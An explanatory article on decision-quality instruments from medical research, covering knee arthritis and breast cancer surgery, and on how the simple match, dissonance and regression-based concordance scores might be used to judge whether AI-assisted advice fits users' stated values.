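# Measuring whether AI-assisted decisions match users' stated values

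## What makes a decision good when people want different things

Some decisions have no answer that is right for everyone, so advice on them is hard to grade. One test is whether people who take the advice choose what fits their stated values. Medical researchers have spent some thirty years building survey instruments for this test, because patients with the same disease often have good reason to want different treatments. People now ask AI systems for advice on similar decisions, and the instruments might also be useful for assessing that advice, though nearly all the evidence on how they perform comes from medicine.

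Two people may have equally arthritic knees and know the same facts about treatment. The facts here come from the answer key to a questionnaire for such patients, last updated in 2012 and reproduced in *Measuring Decision Quality* (Sepucha and Fowler, 2013). Without surgery the pain usually gets worse, though exercise, physical therapy and over-the-counter painkillers help some people. Of 100 people who have the knee replaced, about 90 have less pain afterwards and about 5 have a serious complication within three months. Most people take two to six months to get back to their usual activities.

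Two people can make opposite decisions about the same operation without either making a mistake. A retired hill walker has the operation because she can no longer walk far and her daughter can look after her while she recovers. A man who runs a repair shop alone decides against it because he would lose his customers if he closed for three months, and he finds the pain bearable with exercise and tablets. If they swapped decisions, both would be worse off by their own standards.

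Real patients differ in similar ways. Sepucha, Stacey, Clay and colleagues (2011), in *Decision quality instrument for treatment of hip and knee osteoarthritis*, asked patients which three goals mattered most to them. Avoiding a long recovery was one of the three for 28% of those who had surgery and 59% of those who did not.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to take a job in another city. The job pays more and is more interesting, but her parents live near her current home. She could know everything about the salary, the rents and the train times and still not know whether to take it, and two people with the same offer could sensibly choose differently.

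Questions like hers are common. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, randomly sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and narrowed them to about 639,000 from unique users. An automatic classifier identified roughly 6% of these, or about 38,000, as conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Of those, 26% were about work and careers. These figures cover only Claude's users, and the transcripts do not show what people went on to do. Anthropic also treats what good AI guidance is, and how to measure it, as open questions.

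### Preference-sensitive decisions and decision quality

The knee and the job are both preference-sensitive decisions, which are choices between reasonable options where the best one depends on what the person values. *Dual equipoise shared decision making* credits the term to Wennberg, a researcher who studied why doctors in different places treat the same disease differently. He distinguished preference-sensitive care from "effective care", which rests on strong evidence and should be given to every suitable patient.

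The idea came from research on prostate surgery. *Medical care epidemiology and unwarranted variation* recounts that in the early 1980s, some regions of the United States operated on far more men with enlarged prostates than others did. Local urologists held different theories about the benefits and harms, and patients usually did what their urologist recommended. Later studies found that the operation made urination easier but caused incontinence and sexual dysfunction much more often than doctors had thought. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the man. A urologist who relies on his own estimate of what the average patient wants can be right about the average and still misadvise many patients. A chatbot that gave every user with that job offer the same answer would have the same fault.

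*Policy support for patient-centered care* (Sepucha, Fowler and Mulley, 2004) defines decision quality as the extent to which a choice reflects the considered preferences of a well-informed person and is carried out. Most of the instruments follow this definition. "Considered" rules out a snap reaction, and "well-informed" rules out a preference that rests on a mistake, such as wanting knee surgery because you believe it never goes wrong.

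Definitions differ on whether a good decision must be carried out. IPDAS, an international collaboration that sets standards for patient decision aids (leaflets, videos and websites that lay out the options), has used a definition that requires only that the decision be consistent with the patient's informed values. The difference matters for an adviser who can't control events. If the user decides to take the job and the employer then withdraws the offer, the decision meets the IPDAS definition but not the 2004 one.

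Researchers have measured patients' knowledge much more often than concordance, the fit between a person's stated values or preference and the option chosen. *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids* covers 86 studies and counts 59 uses of an instrument for patients' knowledge, compared with 13 studies that reported on concordance.

Five words that everyday speech runs together need separate meanings here.

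| Term | The hill walker | The user with a job offer |
|---|---|---|
| Value: what matters to a person across many decisions | Independence | Closeness to family |
| Goal: what the person wants from this decision | To walk without limits from the knee | To see her parents every week |
| Preference: the option the person leans towards | Surgery | Staying where she is |
| Choice: what the person decides to do | Has the operation | Turns the job down |
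| Outcome: what happens afterwards | Less pain, or a blood clot | A promotion at her old firm, or a layoff |

The knee questionnaire measures most of these separately. Patients rate five goals from 0 to 10, then tick the treatment they wanted (surgery, non-surgical options, or "I am not sure"), and in a later part tick the treatments they have had. In this field, stated values are the goals and concerns a person reports as important to a particular decision. So researchers mostly record goals and have to assume that the broader values lie behind them.

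It is most important to judge a decision separately from its outcome, because a good decision can turn out badly. Suppose the hill walker knew the odds, thought about what she wanted, and chose surgery because walking mattered most to her, but then became one of the 5 in 100 with a serious complication. Her decision was as good as that of a neighbour who reasoned the same way and healed without trouble. A bad decision can also turn out well, as when a surgeon talks a patient into an operation he did not want and he recovers very well.

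### The argument behind the instruments

Every instrument that scores a choice against stated values relies on the same short argument, whether or not its developers spell it out:

1. In a preference-sensitive decision, no option is best apart from what the person values.
2. What the person states represents what he or she values.
3. A good choice follows from those values.

If all of this holds, a researcher can judge a choice by comparing it with the user's stated values, without knowing which option is best.

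The claim that statements represent values is open to doubt, because advice can change what people state and ratings can be hard to interpret even without advice. *Recognizing difficult trade-offs* reports a survey of 810 patients in which ratings of the importance of comfort and of living as long as possible were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.08). The researchers had expected one to fall as the other rose. The other two claims also have limits, which affect which decisions the scores suit.

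#### Is there really no best option?

*A review of decision support, risk communication and patient information tools* gives the repair of fractures and serious cuts as examples of care where one treatment is clearly superior and asking about the patient's values would add little or nothing. For such care, Sepucha and Fowler suggest counting how many eligible patients get the effective treatment.

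A person's values can change which of two options ranks higher only when each option is better than the other at something. To see why, suppose we score each option on every consideration, multiply each score by the weight the person gives that consideration, and add up the results. An option that scores higher on every consideration gets the higher total whatever the weights are, as long as none is negative and at least one is above zero. Advice that favours an option worse on every consideration should therefore be judged on its accuracy.

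Most real advice involves questions of both fact and value. According to the answer key for the knee questionnaire, calcium pills do not relieve knee pain, so a chatbot that recommended them for that purpose would be wrong whatever the user's values. But whether the likely relief is worth a few months of recovery depends on the user's values as well as the facts.

*How to integrate individual patient values and preferences in clinical practice guidelines* notes that some decisions are more preference-sensitive than others, though one could say that all of them are, since a patient can always choose to do nothing. It seems more useful to compare decisions by how many well-informed people would want something other than the usual recommendation.

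*Informing And Involving Patients To Improve The Quality Of Medical Decisions* (Fowler, Levin and Sepucha, 2011) uses the example of statins, which lower cholesterol. If 200 people with high cholesterol and no other sign of heart disease took a statin every day for five years, one would avoid a heart attack or death. Among 200 people who already have heart disease, between two and ten would. Fowler and colleagues argue that both groups face a real decision, because only the patient can say how much the benefits, risks and costs matter to them. They accept that informed patients will therefore not always choose the safest or most effective option. Still, more people would probably decline the drug when the chance of benefit is 1 in 200 than when it is 10 in 200.

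A presentation posted by the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, applies the idea of decision quality only to patients who "meet clinical criteria", so a doctor has already ruled out the bad options before anyone asks about goals. Chatbot users mostly lack this screening, and nobody does it for the user with the job offer. If the new employer is close to bankruptcy and the adviser fails to mention it, the adviser deserves no credit even if her choice perfectly fits her stated values.

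#### Does a good choice follow from the highest-rated goals?

Suppose the user rates living near her parents at 10, interesting work at 8, salary at 7 and a larger home at 6. If she takes the job, she gives up the goal she rated highest and gains on the other three. This choice goes against her values if her top-rated goal must come first, but it fits them if the ratings are added up, because the three gains total 21 against a loss of 10. People reason in both ways, and the ratings alone don't show which way she was reasoning.

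The ratings also leave out how much the options differ on each goal. Salary may matter a lot to her in general but hardly at all in this decision if the raise is tiny. Her parents may matter to her more than anything, but with a fast train she could still see them nearly as often. To work out which choice follows from her values, a researcher would need to know both how much she cares about each goal and how much she could gain or lose on it.

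This problem arises in the arthritis data. Sepucha, Stacey and colleagues found that 78% of the patients who did not have surgery put pain relief among their top three goals. According to the answer key, surgery is the treatment most likely to relieve the pain. A scorer who judged decisions only by pain relief would mark a large share of these patients as having chosen badly, even though 59% of the group also wanted to avoid a long recovery and 41% wanted to avoid surgery itself.

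*Decision Quality*, from MGH Decision Sciences, the Massachusetts General Hospital group that developed many of the instruments, reports that no goal distinguished patients who had treatment for coronary artery disease from those who did not. Patients who felt very strongly about not being cut open were just as likely to have bypass surgery as those who minded less. They may have given up that goal for others that mattered more, such as staying alive, or perhaps nobody asked them what they wanted. The group leaves open whether the measurement was flawed or patients had little part in the decisions, and a low score alone cannot show which.

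### Two rival standards

Economists often prefer to infer what people want from what they do, an approach known as revealed preference. In its simplest version, if the user takes the job, then she preferred it and the advice succeeded. Actions are useful evidence because they take more effort than words, and a person who rates exercise at 10 but never exercises may value it less than she says. But this version counts every choice as a success, so an adviser who pressured the user into moving would do as well as one who helped her think. Choices can also reflect an adviser's views, as in the prostate example, where regional surgery rates looked like patients' wishes but mainly reflected their urologists' theories. A stricter version compares the new choice with the person's earlier ones. This allows for a mismatch, but it counts against anyone who has changed her mind for good reasons.

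The other rival standard is later well-being, which counts advice as successful if the person is doing well a year on, whether the researcher measures pain, income or satisfaction with life. Unlike stated values, it can reveal when people were wrong about what would make them happy. Its weakness is that luck affects the outcome, as with the hill walker's complication, and nobody sees how the other option would have gone. A researcher can average out the luck by randomly assigning many people to different advisers, but the comparison still uses a scale that the researcher picked. That scale may not reflect what mattered to the person, since someone who moved to give her children a better school may have known that she would be lonelier.

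The standards can lead to different conclusions about the same person. If a user says that her parents matter most, takes the job anyway and is happy a year later, her decision is a success by revealed preference and later well-being, but a failure by a score based on her top-rated goal. More data would not settle which standard to use, because that depends on what advice is for. The case for stated values is that they judge a decision by the person's own account of what matters, and that a researcher can apply them soon after the decision, before luck has had much effect.

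### Reliability and validity

Whatever the standard, a score has to be reliable enough to use. Reliability is the degree to which an instrument produces the same result when nothing relevant has changed. The obvious check is to give people the same questionnaire twice, a few weeks apart.

Researchers usually report the agreement as an intraclass correlation, or ICC. In its simplest form, this is the variance between people divided by the total variance, which also includes the variation within each person from one occasion to the next. The ICC is 1 when every person repeats their score exactly and 0 when the differences between people are all noise. In the arthritis study, 91 patients took the knowledge questions again after about four weeks, and the ICC was 0.80. For ratings of how important it was to avoid a long recovery, the ICC was only 0.55, so nearly half of the variation in those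 ratings did not come from stable differences between patients. Either the question is poor or people's views on recovery time really do change.

Cronbach's alpha measures how closely the items in a questionnaire vary together, and it requires people to answer the questionnaire only once. For *k* items, alpha is *k*/(*k* − 1) multiplied by (1 − the sum of the item variances ÷ the variance of the total score). A value near 1 means that people who score high on one item tend to score high on the rest. This is useful when all the items are meant to measure one thing, such as a feeling of regret, but it is the wrong test for a list of separate facts or goals. Sepucha and Fowler did not compute alpha for the knowledge score because they judged that its items do not draw on a single underlying trait. Similarly, a person who wants pain relief may not want to avoid surgery, so a low alpha across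 a list of goals would not be a defect.

A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too heavy is reliable and still wrong. Validity is the degree to which an instrument measures what it is said to measure, and researchers look for it in several ways:

- Content validity: the questions cover what matters to the decision. For the arthritis instruments, 88 patients and 51 clinical experts rated the candidate facts and goals.
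- Construct validity: the scores relate to other measures as theory predicts. Sepucha and Fowler expected patients who were more involved in a decision to be more willing to make it again, and found this for 12 of 15 decisions.
- Discriminant validity: the scores separate groups that ought to differ. On the knee questions, health care providers and patients differed by 21 percentage points on average. (Elsewhere in psychology the term usually means that a score does *not* track measures of unrelated things.)
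- Predictive validity: the scores forecast something later, such as less regret among patients whose treatment matched their goals.

Criterion validity, meaning agreement with a trusted independent measure, is the hardest kind of validity to establish. Researchers can come close when they measure what happens in conversations between doctors and patients. They have compared breast cancer patients' reports of these conversations with recordings and found that the two generally agreed. There is no comparable record of how well a choice fits a person's values, so researchers have to support a concordance score with indirect evidence.

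## Scoring the fit between stated goals and the choice made

Researchers use a person's own answers to score how well a choice fits that person's values, but they have not agreed on a single method. A review of decision aids led by Sepucha (2013) found no standard measure of decision quality.

Sepucha and Fowler describe three scores they have used with the Decision Quality Instrument (DQI): the simple match, the dissonance score and the model-based concordance score. The DQI is a survey that measures knowledge, goals and the decision process for one specific medical decision, and the knee questionnaire is one version of it. The three scores use the same few answers but can give conflicting results for the same patient. The studies behind them are all medical.

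Two imaginary patients, Marta and Joan, illustrate the disagreement. Both had knee arthritis, wanted a knee replacement and got one. On the scale from 0 to 10, both rated avoiding surgery at 6 and avoiding a long recovery at 8. Their answers differed only on not being limited in what they could do, which Marta rated at 10 and Joan at 8.

### The simple match

The simple match compares the treatment a patient ticked as her preference with the treatment she had, which the researcher learns from her or her medical records. A patient matches if the two are the same, as they are for Marta and Joan, and a clinic's score is the percentage of its patients who match.

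A patient who ticks "I am not sure" is never scored as a match, whatever treatment she has. Sepucha and Fowler defend this rule because the clinical team should help patients reach a preference, so an undecided patient is a sign of a gap in care. The rule makes sense for judging the clinic but less sense for judging the patient's choice, because someone can be undecided between two options and still end up with the one that suits her.

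Critics object that the score sets a low bar because most people who have an operation have agreed to it. The prostate patients who followed their urologists' advice in the early 1980s would probably have passed, since many would have said afterwards that they had wanted surgery.

A recent survey shows how easy it can be to pass a test of fit between goals and choices. Tan, Lopez-Olivo and colleagues (2026), in *Development and psychometric evaluation of a decision quality instrument for lung cancer*, analysed answers from 264 people who had been screened for lung cancer within the past year. When asked whether they had wanted to be screened, 245 (92.8%) said yes and were counted as matches. But only seven of the 264 knew how much screening lowers the chance of dying from lung cancer. The researchers dropped that question from the knowledge score because too few people answered it correctly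 for it to separate the well informed from the rest.

The survey also covered only people who had been screened, so it left out anyone who wanted a scan and never had one. Sepucha and Fowler accept that surveys of patients who have had an operation or a test miss everyone who decided against it. But they argue that the decisions of patients who go ahead matter most, and that clinics can easily find these patients in their records.

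They also acknowledge criticism that the simple match is too easy to pass, but they reply that it would still be an important step forward to know that clinics ask patients what they want and then provide it.

### The dissonance score

A simple match gives no clue to why a patient wanted a treatment. Fowler, Gallagher, Drake and Sepucha tried to get closer to the reasons in *Decision dissonance* (2013). Sepucha and Fowler's memorandum, written while that paper was in press, sets out the rule:

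1. Patients rate the importance of each goal and concern from 0 to 10.
2. The researcher picks out the ones that count against the treatment the patient had.
3. The dissonance score is the average of those ratings.

If there are *k* such considerations and the patient rates them *r*₁ to *r*ₖ, the score is (*r*₁ + … + *r*ₖ) ÷ *k*. A higher score means a worse fit. On the knee questionnaire, avoiding surgery and avoiding a long recovery count against having the operation. Marta and Joan each rated these 6 and 8, respectively, so each has a dissonance score of (6 + 8) ÷ 2 = 7. The rule has no pass mark, so a 7 means little until we compare it with other patients' scores.

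Despite its name, the dissonance score does not measure cognitive dissonance, which the psychologist Leon Festinger described in the 1950s as the discomfort people feel when their beliefs or actions conflict. A patient can score 9 and be completely at ease with her decision.

The two kinds of dissonance can move in opposite directions. After an operation, a patient might ease her discomfort by deciding that she never minded surgery much, which would lower both her rating for avoiding surgery and her dissonance score. In the arthritis study by Sepucha, Stacey and colleagues, patients who had surgery rated avoiding it at 3.9 on average, compared with 6.7 for those who did not have it. But half of the patients answered 11 months or more after the decision, so it is unclear how much of this difference existed when they decided.

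#### What the average leaves out

The score leaves out what the patient hoped to gain. Joan would still have scored 7 if she had rated the goal of not being limited at 0, even though she would then have had much less reason to have the operation. People often accept serious drawbacks to get something they want very much, and doing so worsens their score.

Sepucha and Fowler report two other criticisms: the short list of goals may leave out whatever mattered most to a particular patient, and the score gives every concern equal weight. A patient can rate one concern higher than another, but an 8 for recovery time always counts as much as an 8 for avoiding surgery, even if she would have put up with any recovery and was terrified of the operation.

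The choice of items also affects the score. If the researcher adds the cost of surgery to the list and Marta rates it at 2, her score falls from 7 to 5.3, though her views have not changed.

Comparing dissonance scores between treatments can also mislead. Of the seven goals in the 2011 arthritis study, three count against surgery (avoiding surgery, a long recovery and the costs) and four count against going without it (relieving pain, not being limited, and avoiding over-the-counter and prescription medicines). If we sort the goals this way and use the study's average ratings, patients who had surgery have a dissonance score of about 5 and the others about 7. This difference could mean that more of the non-surgical patients had the wrong treatment, but they would tend to score higher even if they had all chosen well, because nearly everyone with arthritis wants less pain and this goal always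 counts against going without surgery.

Sepucha and Fowler do not claim to have solved these problems. They say that rating goals reveals more about why a patient might choose one option over another, and that more detailed assessments may help with clinical care and quality improvement. That seems right for an individual patient. If Marta's surgeon saw before the operation that she had rated a long recovery at 8, he could ask who would look after her.

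### The model-based concordance score

The third method takes account of benefits as well as drawbacks. It compares each patient's treatment with what patients who had similar goals usually did. Researchers build it as follows:

1. They collect goal ratings and treatments from many patients who faced the same decision.
2. They fit a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no result. Here the result is whether the patient had surgery.
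3. They use the model to calculate each patient's probability of surgery from his or her own ratings.
4. They count a match if the probability is above 0.5 and the patient had surgery, or if it is 0.5 or lower and the patient did not.
5. They report the percentage of patients who match.

Sepucha, Stacey and colleagues fitted their model to 382 patients, of whom 235 had had surgery. They tested seven goals, along with age, gender, education and whether the bad joint was a hip or a knee. Only two goals and the joint still helped to predict surgery once the researchers considered everything together. The equation appears in the MGH Health Decision Sciences Center's *Hip and Knee Osteoarthritis Decision Quality Instrument User Guide* (2014):

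log-odds of surgery = −4.25 + 0.5844 × (importance of not being limited) − 0.2290 × (importance of avoiding surgery) + 0.9681 if the joint is a hip

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of surgery. We convert them back to a probability with *p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−log-odds)). The probability is above 0.5 when the log-odds are positive and below 0.5 when they are negative.

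Marta's log-odds are −4.25 + 5.844 − 1.374 = 0.22, a probability of 0.55. She had surgery, so her choice counts as a match. Joan's log-odds are −4.25 + 4.675 − 1.374 = −0.95, a probability of 0.28. She also had surgery, so her choice counts as a mismatch.

Here are both patients' results, along with Joan's as they would have been if she had given the same answers about a hip.

| | Marta (knee) | Joan (knee) | Joan, if it were a hip |
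|---|---|---|---|
| Not being limited | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Avoiding surgery | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Avoiding a long recovery | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Treatment wanted and received | Surgery | Surgery | Surgery |
| Simple match | Match | Match | Match |
| Dissonance score | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Predicted probability of surgery | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.505 |
| Model-based result | Match | Mismatch | Match |

The scores disagree because they use different answers. Marta and Joan differ only in their answers about not being limited, and the model is the only one of the three scores that includes those answers. If Joan had rated a long recovery at 2 instead of 8, her dissonance score would have dropped to 4 and nothing else would have changed, because recovery time is not in the model. If she had ticked "I am not sure", she would have failed the simple match, but her other two results would have stayed the same.

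Joan's 0.28 means that an estimated 28 in 100 patients with her ratings had surgery, not that surgery had a 28% chance of being right for her. All 28 would count as mismatches, even if each had a good reason that the two goals do not cover.

#### One set of weights for everyone

The model uses population weights, so it applies the same trade-off between the two goals to everyone. One extra point for not being limited always offsets about two and a half extra points for avoiding surgery (0.5844 ÷ 0.2290). We can use the equation to calculate how strongly a patient can want to avoid surgery before the model stops predicting surgery.

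| Rating for not being limited | Highest rating for avoiding surgery at which the model predicts surgery: knee | The same for a hip |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 10 |
| 9 | 4 | 8 |
| 8 | 1 | 6 |
| 7 | Never predicts surgery | 3 |
| 6 | Never predicts surgery | 0 |
| 5 or lower | Never predicts surgery | Never predicts surgery |

Some of these results are hard to accept. Surgery can never count as a match for a knee patient who rates not being limited at 7, even if she has no objection to an operation. A hip patient who rates both goals at 10 has a predicted probability of 0.57, so if she avoids surgery, the model classifies her treatment as not matching her goals, even though she gave avoiding surgery the highest possible rating.

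The top row matters most because 77% of the patients in the study rated not being limited at 10. For knee patients who gave that rating, the result depends only on whether they rated avoiding surgery at 6 or lower. For hip patients who gave it, their other ratings make no difference.

Pain relief has no weight in the equation, although 97% of the patients who had surgery put it among their top three goals. A regression gives weight to answers that differ between people who had surgery and people who did not, and 71% of patients in this study rated pain relief at 10, which left little difference to find. A goal can therefore be the main reason for nearly everyone's operation without helping to predict who will have one.

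Sepucha, Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that individuals may weight the goals differently and that patients care about things missing from the model. But they argue that its predictions still fit the preferences patients stated directly, since the average predicted probability of surgery was 0.74 for those who preferred surgery and 0.40 for those who preferred other treatments. It was 0.59 for those who were unsure, so the model would often count an unsure patient who had surgery as a match, while the simple match never would.

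#### Two options only

This kind of regression needs a yes-or-no outcome, so researchers have to reduce every decision to two options. For arthritis, they group exercise, painkillers, injections and weight loss as "non-surgical", so a man who wanted injections but got only painkillers counts the same as one who got injections. The simple match on the knee questionnaire has the same defect, but a researcher can fix it by listing more treatments to tick. Fixing the regression would need a more complicated model and more patients.

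This would be a bigger problem outside medicine. The user with the job offer might take it, turn it down, or ask to work from her present city, and a researcher would struggle to find several hundred other people who faced the same choice with the same goals. To score a simple match, the researcher would need only the user's own answers.

### Learning from choices already made

Overall, 73% of the arthritis patients had the treatment that the model predicted. Since 62% of them had surgery, predicting surgery for everyone would have been correct 62% of the time. Using patients' goals and which joint was affected therefore improved accuracy by about 11 percentage points.

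The same caution applies when comparing conditions. Sepucha, Belkora and colleagues (2012) reported a model-based score of 89% in a survey about breast cancer surgery, also titled *Measuring decision quality*. Without knowing how many patients had each operation, we cannot say whether their surgeons were more attentive to patients' goals or most patients had the same operation.

A more basic objection is that the regression defines a good match by the treatments people have already had. If those treatments reflected something other than patients' goals, the model's definition of a good match does too.

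Suppose the surgeons in a town operate on 90 of every 100 knee patients regardless of what the patients want. The patients' ratings of their goals are then unrelated to treatment, so a regression gives those ratings weights of about zero and predicts a 90% chance of surgery for everyone. The 90 patients who had surgery count as matches and the ten who didn't count as mismatches, so the town's concordance score is 90%.

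Real surgeons are not this indifferent, but there is good reason to think that treatment often depends on things other than patients' goals. *Shared Decision Making* (2013), an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, reports that the rate of joint replacement for hip arthritis among Medicare patients varied as much as fivefold across more than 300 hospital regions in the United States, and the rate of surgery for lower back pain varied nearly sixfold. Patients' goals are unlikely to differ that much between regions. Krumholz (2013), in *Variations in Health Care, Patient Preferences, and High-Quality Decision-Making*, also notes that factors outside the patient may influence such variation. Fowler and colleagues go further, saying that physicians make most medical decisions with little input from patients. If they are right, a model fitted to past treatments partly describes physicians'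 preferences.

In the imaginary town, a researcher who looked at the weights would notice that the goals had no effect. A bias that pushes every patient in the same direction is harder to notice when their goals still affect the choice. Suppose more cautious surgeons had halved the odds of surgery for every patient in the arthritis study. The weights on the two goals would stay the same, but the constant in the equation would fall by 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. Marta's predicted probability would drop from 0.55 to 0.38, and she would become a mismatch even though her goals and her choice had stayed the same.

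Recruitment can have the same effect. Sepucha, Stacey and colleagues selected patients to reach at least 100 in each key group, such as those who had surgery and those who did not, so the proportion of their sample who had surgery depends partly on this selection. If they had recruited twice as many non-surgical patients with the same spread of ratings, the odds of surgery in the sample would have halved, and Marta would again be a mismatch.

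It is difficult to tell whether the extra 0.9681 for hips reflects a bias or a good reason, because either would produce a positive number in the equation. Hip patients may be right to choose surgery more readily, because it relieves pain more often. According to the answer key in the MGH Health Decision Sciences Center's guide, about 90 in 100 people have less pain after a hip replacement, compared with about 80 in 100 after a knee replacement (the 2012 key gave 90 for knees). But surgeons may also recommend hip replacements more readily for reasons of their own.

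Agreement with patients' stated preferences only partly answers this objection. If a surgeon persuades most of his patients to want surgery, they will say they prefer it and will also have it. The model's predictions would then fit their preferences quite well, but the surgeon would have influenced both.

The problem could be worse for AI advice, because one chatbot can advise very many people. If it steered most users with job offers towards moving, a regression fitted to those users' choices would predict moving for many of them, so moving would count as a match. Researchers could instead fit the model to the choices of people who had not used the chatbot, but their advisers would have had biases too.

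### Why the authors preferred the simple match

Sepucha and Fowler concluded that the simple match was best for performance measurement (comparing clinics or checking whether they meet a standard) until researchers had standardised the more elaborate methods. They thought it simple and practical. The regression requires statistical skill, and doctors and patients find its result harder to understand.

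These advantages matter most when a score has consequences. Sepucha and Fowler were testing the question about preferred treatment as part of a check before surgery. Patients who did not state a clear preference for the operation would not get through preadmission testing. A patient can understand why a hospital would then stop and talk to her again. It would be much harder to explain to Joan that she could not have the operation she wanted because a model had given her a probability of 0.28.

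In 2016 the National Quality Forum, a US organisation that endorses health care quality measures, endorsed one for hip and knee replacement that includes the preference question. According to the MGH Health Decision Sciences Center, a clinic's score is the percentage of its surgical patients who both clearly preferred surgery and got at least 60% on the knowledge questions. If 90 of a clinic's 100 surgical patients wanted the operation but only 40 of those 90 passed the knowledge questions, the clinic would score 90% on the simple match and 40% on the combined measure.

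The knowledge requirement partly addresses the complaint about the low bar. The Multidimensional Measure of Informed Choice, another questionnaire-based measure, also combines knowledge with a comparison of what people favour and what they do. The Center reports that the combined measure has differed by about 15 percentage points between sites that try to involve patients in decisions and sites that do not. A researcher would need about 150 patients for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, such as 25% against 40%.

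But a patient can know the facts and still be talked into a choice. Suppose the man who runs the repair shop learns everything on the answer key, but his surgeon persuades him that he ought to want a new knee. He ticks "knee replacement surgery", has the operation and loses his customers during the months his shop is closed. The combined measure counts his decision as a success. His ratings might have revealed the problem, since a 10 for avoiding surgery and a 10 for avoiding a long recovery would have produced the highest possible dissonance score.

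## How these scores are built and validated

Researchers cannot count how often the scores are wrong in cases like that of the man with the repair shop, so they test the scores indirectly. Nearly all of these tests come from medicine.

### Writing the questions

To build the hip and knee DQI, its developers reviewed the clinical evidence and ran focus groups with patients. They used the findings to list the facts a patient ought to know and the goals that might affect the choice. According to the MGH Health Decision Sciences Center, 88 patients and 51 clinical experts rated the items for importance, completeness and accuracy. Survey specialists then drafted the questions. In cognitive interviews, ten patients each filled in the draft while an interviewer watched, then explained how they had understood the questions. The developers revised the wording in response.

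Sepucha, Stacey and colleagues tested the resulting questionnaire on two groups. They posted it to 489 patients in the United States who had either received a joint replacement in the past two years or discussed the operation with a doctor and decided against it, and 382 replied. In Canada, 127 patients who were still deciding answered it by telephone as part of a randomised trial of a decision aid. The postal version took 4.5 minutes on average, and patients left few questions blank. But about 95% of the American patients were white and more than half had a college degree, so the results may not hold for other groups or for people who read with difficulty.

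The researchers also checked whether they were asking about the right goals. They planned to consider dropping any goal that fewer than 20% of patients placed among their top three. Two goals fell below that threshold, but the researchers kept both in the analysis. Only 14% of the surgical patients and 5% of the others chose avoiding over-the-counter medicine, and even fewer surgical patients chose avoiding costs.

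Patients picked their top three goals from a list, so this check can identify a listed goal that hardly anyone cares about but not a goal missing from the list. The man with the repair shop could not have ticked "keeping my customers". Some omissions are deliberate. Sepucha, Belkora and colleagues left influences such as a spouse's wishes out of their breast cancer instrument and asked only about the main trade-offs between the two operations.

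All this work covers a single decision, so the user with the job offer would need a new questionnaire with its own facts and goals.

### Whether people give the same answers twice

To test reliability, both teams sent some patients the questionnaire again about a month later. They aimed for an ICC above 0.7 for each goal.

| Arthritis goal | ICC | Breast cancer goal | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relieve pain | 0.81 | Keep the breast | 0.87 |
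| Avoid surgery | 0.80 | Remove the breast for peace of mind | 0.83 |
| Avoid prescription medicine | 0.75 | Avoid radiation | 0.76 |
| Not be limited | 0.74 | Avoid the cancer coming back in the breast | 0.66 |
| Avoid over-the-counter medicine | 0.72 | Avoid serious side effects of radiation | 0.64 |
| Avoid costs | 0.72 | Avoid the hassle of radiation | 0.61 |
| Avoid a long recovery | 0.55 | | |

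All the arthritis goals met the target except avoiding a long recovery, which had an ICC of 0.55. Three of the six breast cancer goals also met it. An unstable rating is a problem only if a score uses it. The arthritis model doesn't include recovery time, so that rating does not affect it, but the dissonance score of every patient who had surgery depends partly on the rating. The breast cancer model uses only the three goals with the highest ICCs.

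Both teams tested the ratings but not the match they calculate from them. Near the cut-off, a small change in a rating can reverse the result. If Marta had rated avoiding surgery again a month later and given it a 7 instead of a 6, her match would have become a mismatch.

The retests also came long after the decisions. The women with breast cancer had been diagnosed about two and a half years earlier on average, an even longer gap than in the arthritis survey. Steady answers at that stage show that people have settled views, but they may have held different views when they chose.

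One way to study this is to survey the same patients at different times. In *Impact of Timing on Measurement of Decision Quality and Shared Decision Making* (2019), women at four cancer centres completed the breast cancer questionnaire one month after surgery and again after a year. If women gradually bring their stated goals into line with the operation they had, concordance should rise between the two surveys. But this design cannot detect changes before the first survey, and some women may have begun adjusting their goals in the month after surgery.

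*Assessing the quality of shared decision making for elective orthopedic surgery* (2021) reports no relationship between decision scores and time since surgery among patients who answered a median of 22 weeks after joint or spine surgery. This is somewhat reassuring, because one might expect more people to claim a clear preference for an operation as time passes. However, the researchers surveyed each patient only once, so they could not see whether anyone's answers had changed.

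Sepucha, Belkora and colleagues also cite a 2009 study by Collins and others, in which women newly diagnosed with breast cancer rated their goals after seeing a decision aid but before meeting their surgeon. The same three goals predicted which operation they had. This is better evidence that the ratings reflect goals the women had before treatment, because neither the surgeon nor the operation could yet have influenced the ratings.

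### Whether the scores separate people who wanted different things

A model that measures fit should give a high probability of surgery to people who wanted surgery and a low one to people who did not. The arthritis model passed this test. Its average prediction was 0.74 for patients who preferred surgery, 0.59 for those who were unsure and 0.40 for those who preferred other treatments, and these differences were too large to attribute to chance.

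The test is easier to pass than it looks. Patients reported their goals, the treatment they preferred and the treatment they had in the same questionnaire, and the researchers had fitted the model to predict the treatment they had. If most patients say they preferred the treatment they had, any model that predicts treatment well will also separate patients by preference.

The researchers also calculated a c-statistic, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had surgery has a higher predicted probability of surgery than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. The arthritis model scored 0.81, which is probably somewhat too high because the researchers tested the model on the same patients they used to build it.

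The breast cancer model did even better. It concerns the choice between a mastectomy, which removes the whole breast, and a lumpectomy with radiation, which removes the tumour and keeps the breast. Average survival is the same after either. The average predicted probability of mastectomy was 0.70 for women who preferred it, 0.30 for those who were unsure and 0.08 for those who preferred a lumpectomy. The c-statistic was 0.95.

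The model's concordance score of 89% is also higher than a simple guess would achieve. Of the 383 women in the analysis, 272 had a lumpectomy, so predicting a lumpectomy for everyone would have been right 71% of the time. Using the women's goals improved on this by 18 percentage points, compared with 11 for the arthritis model.

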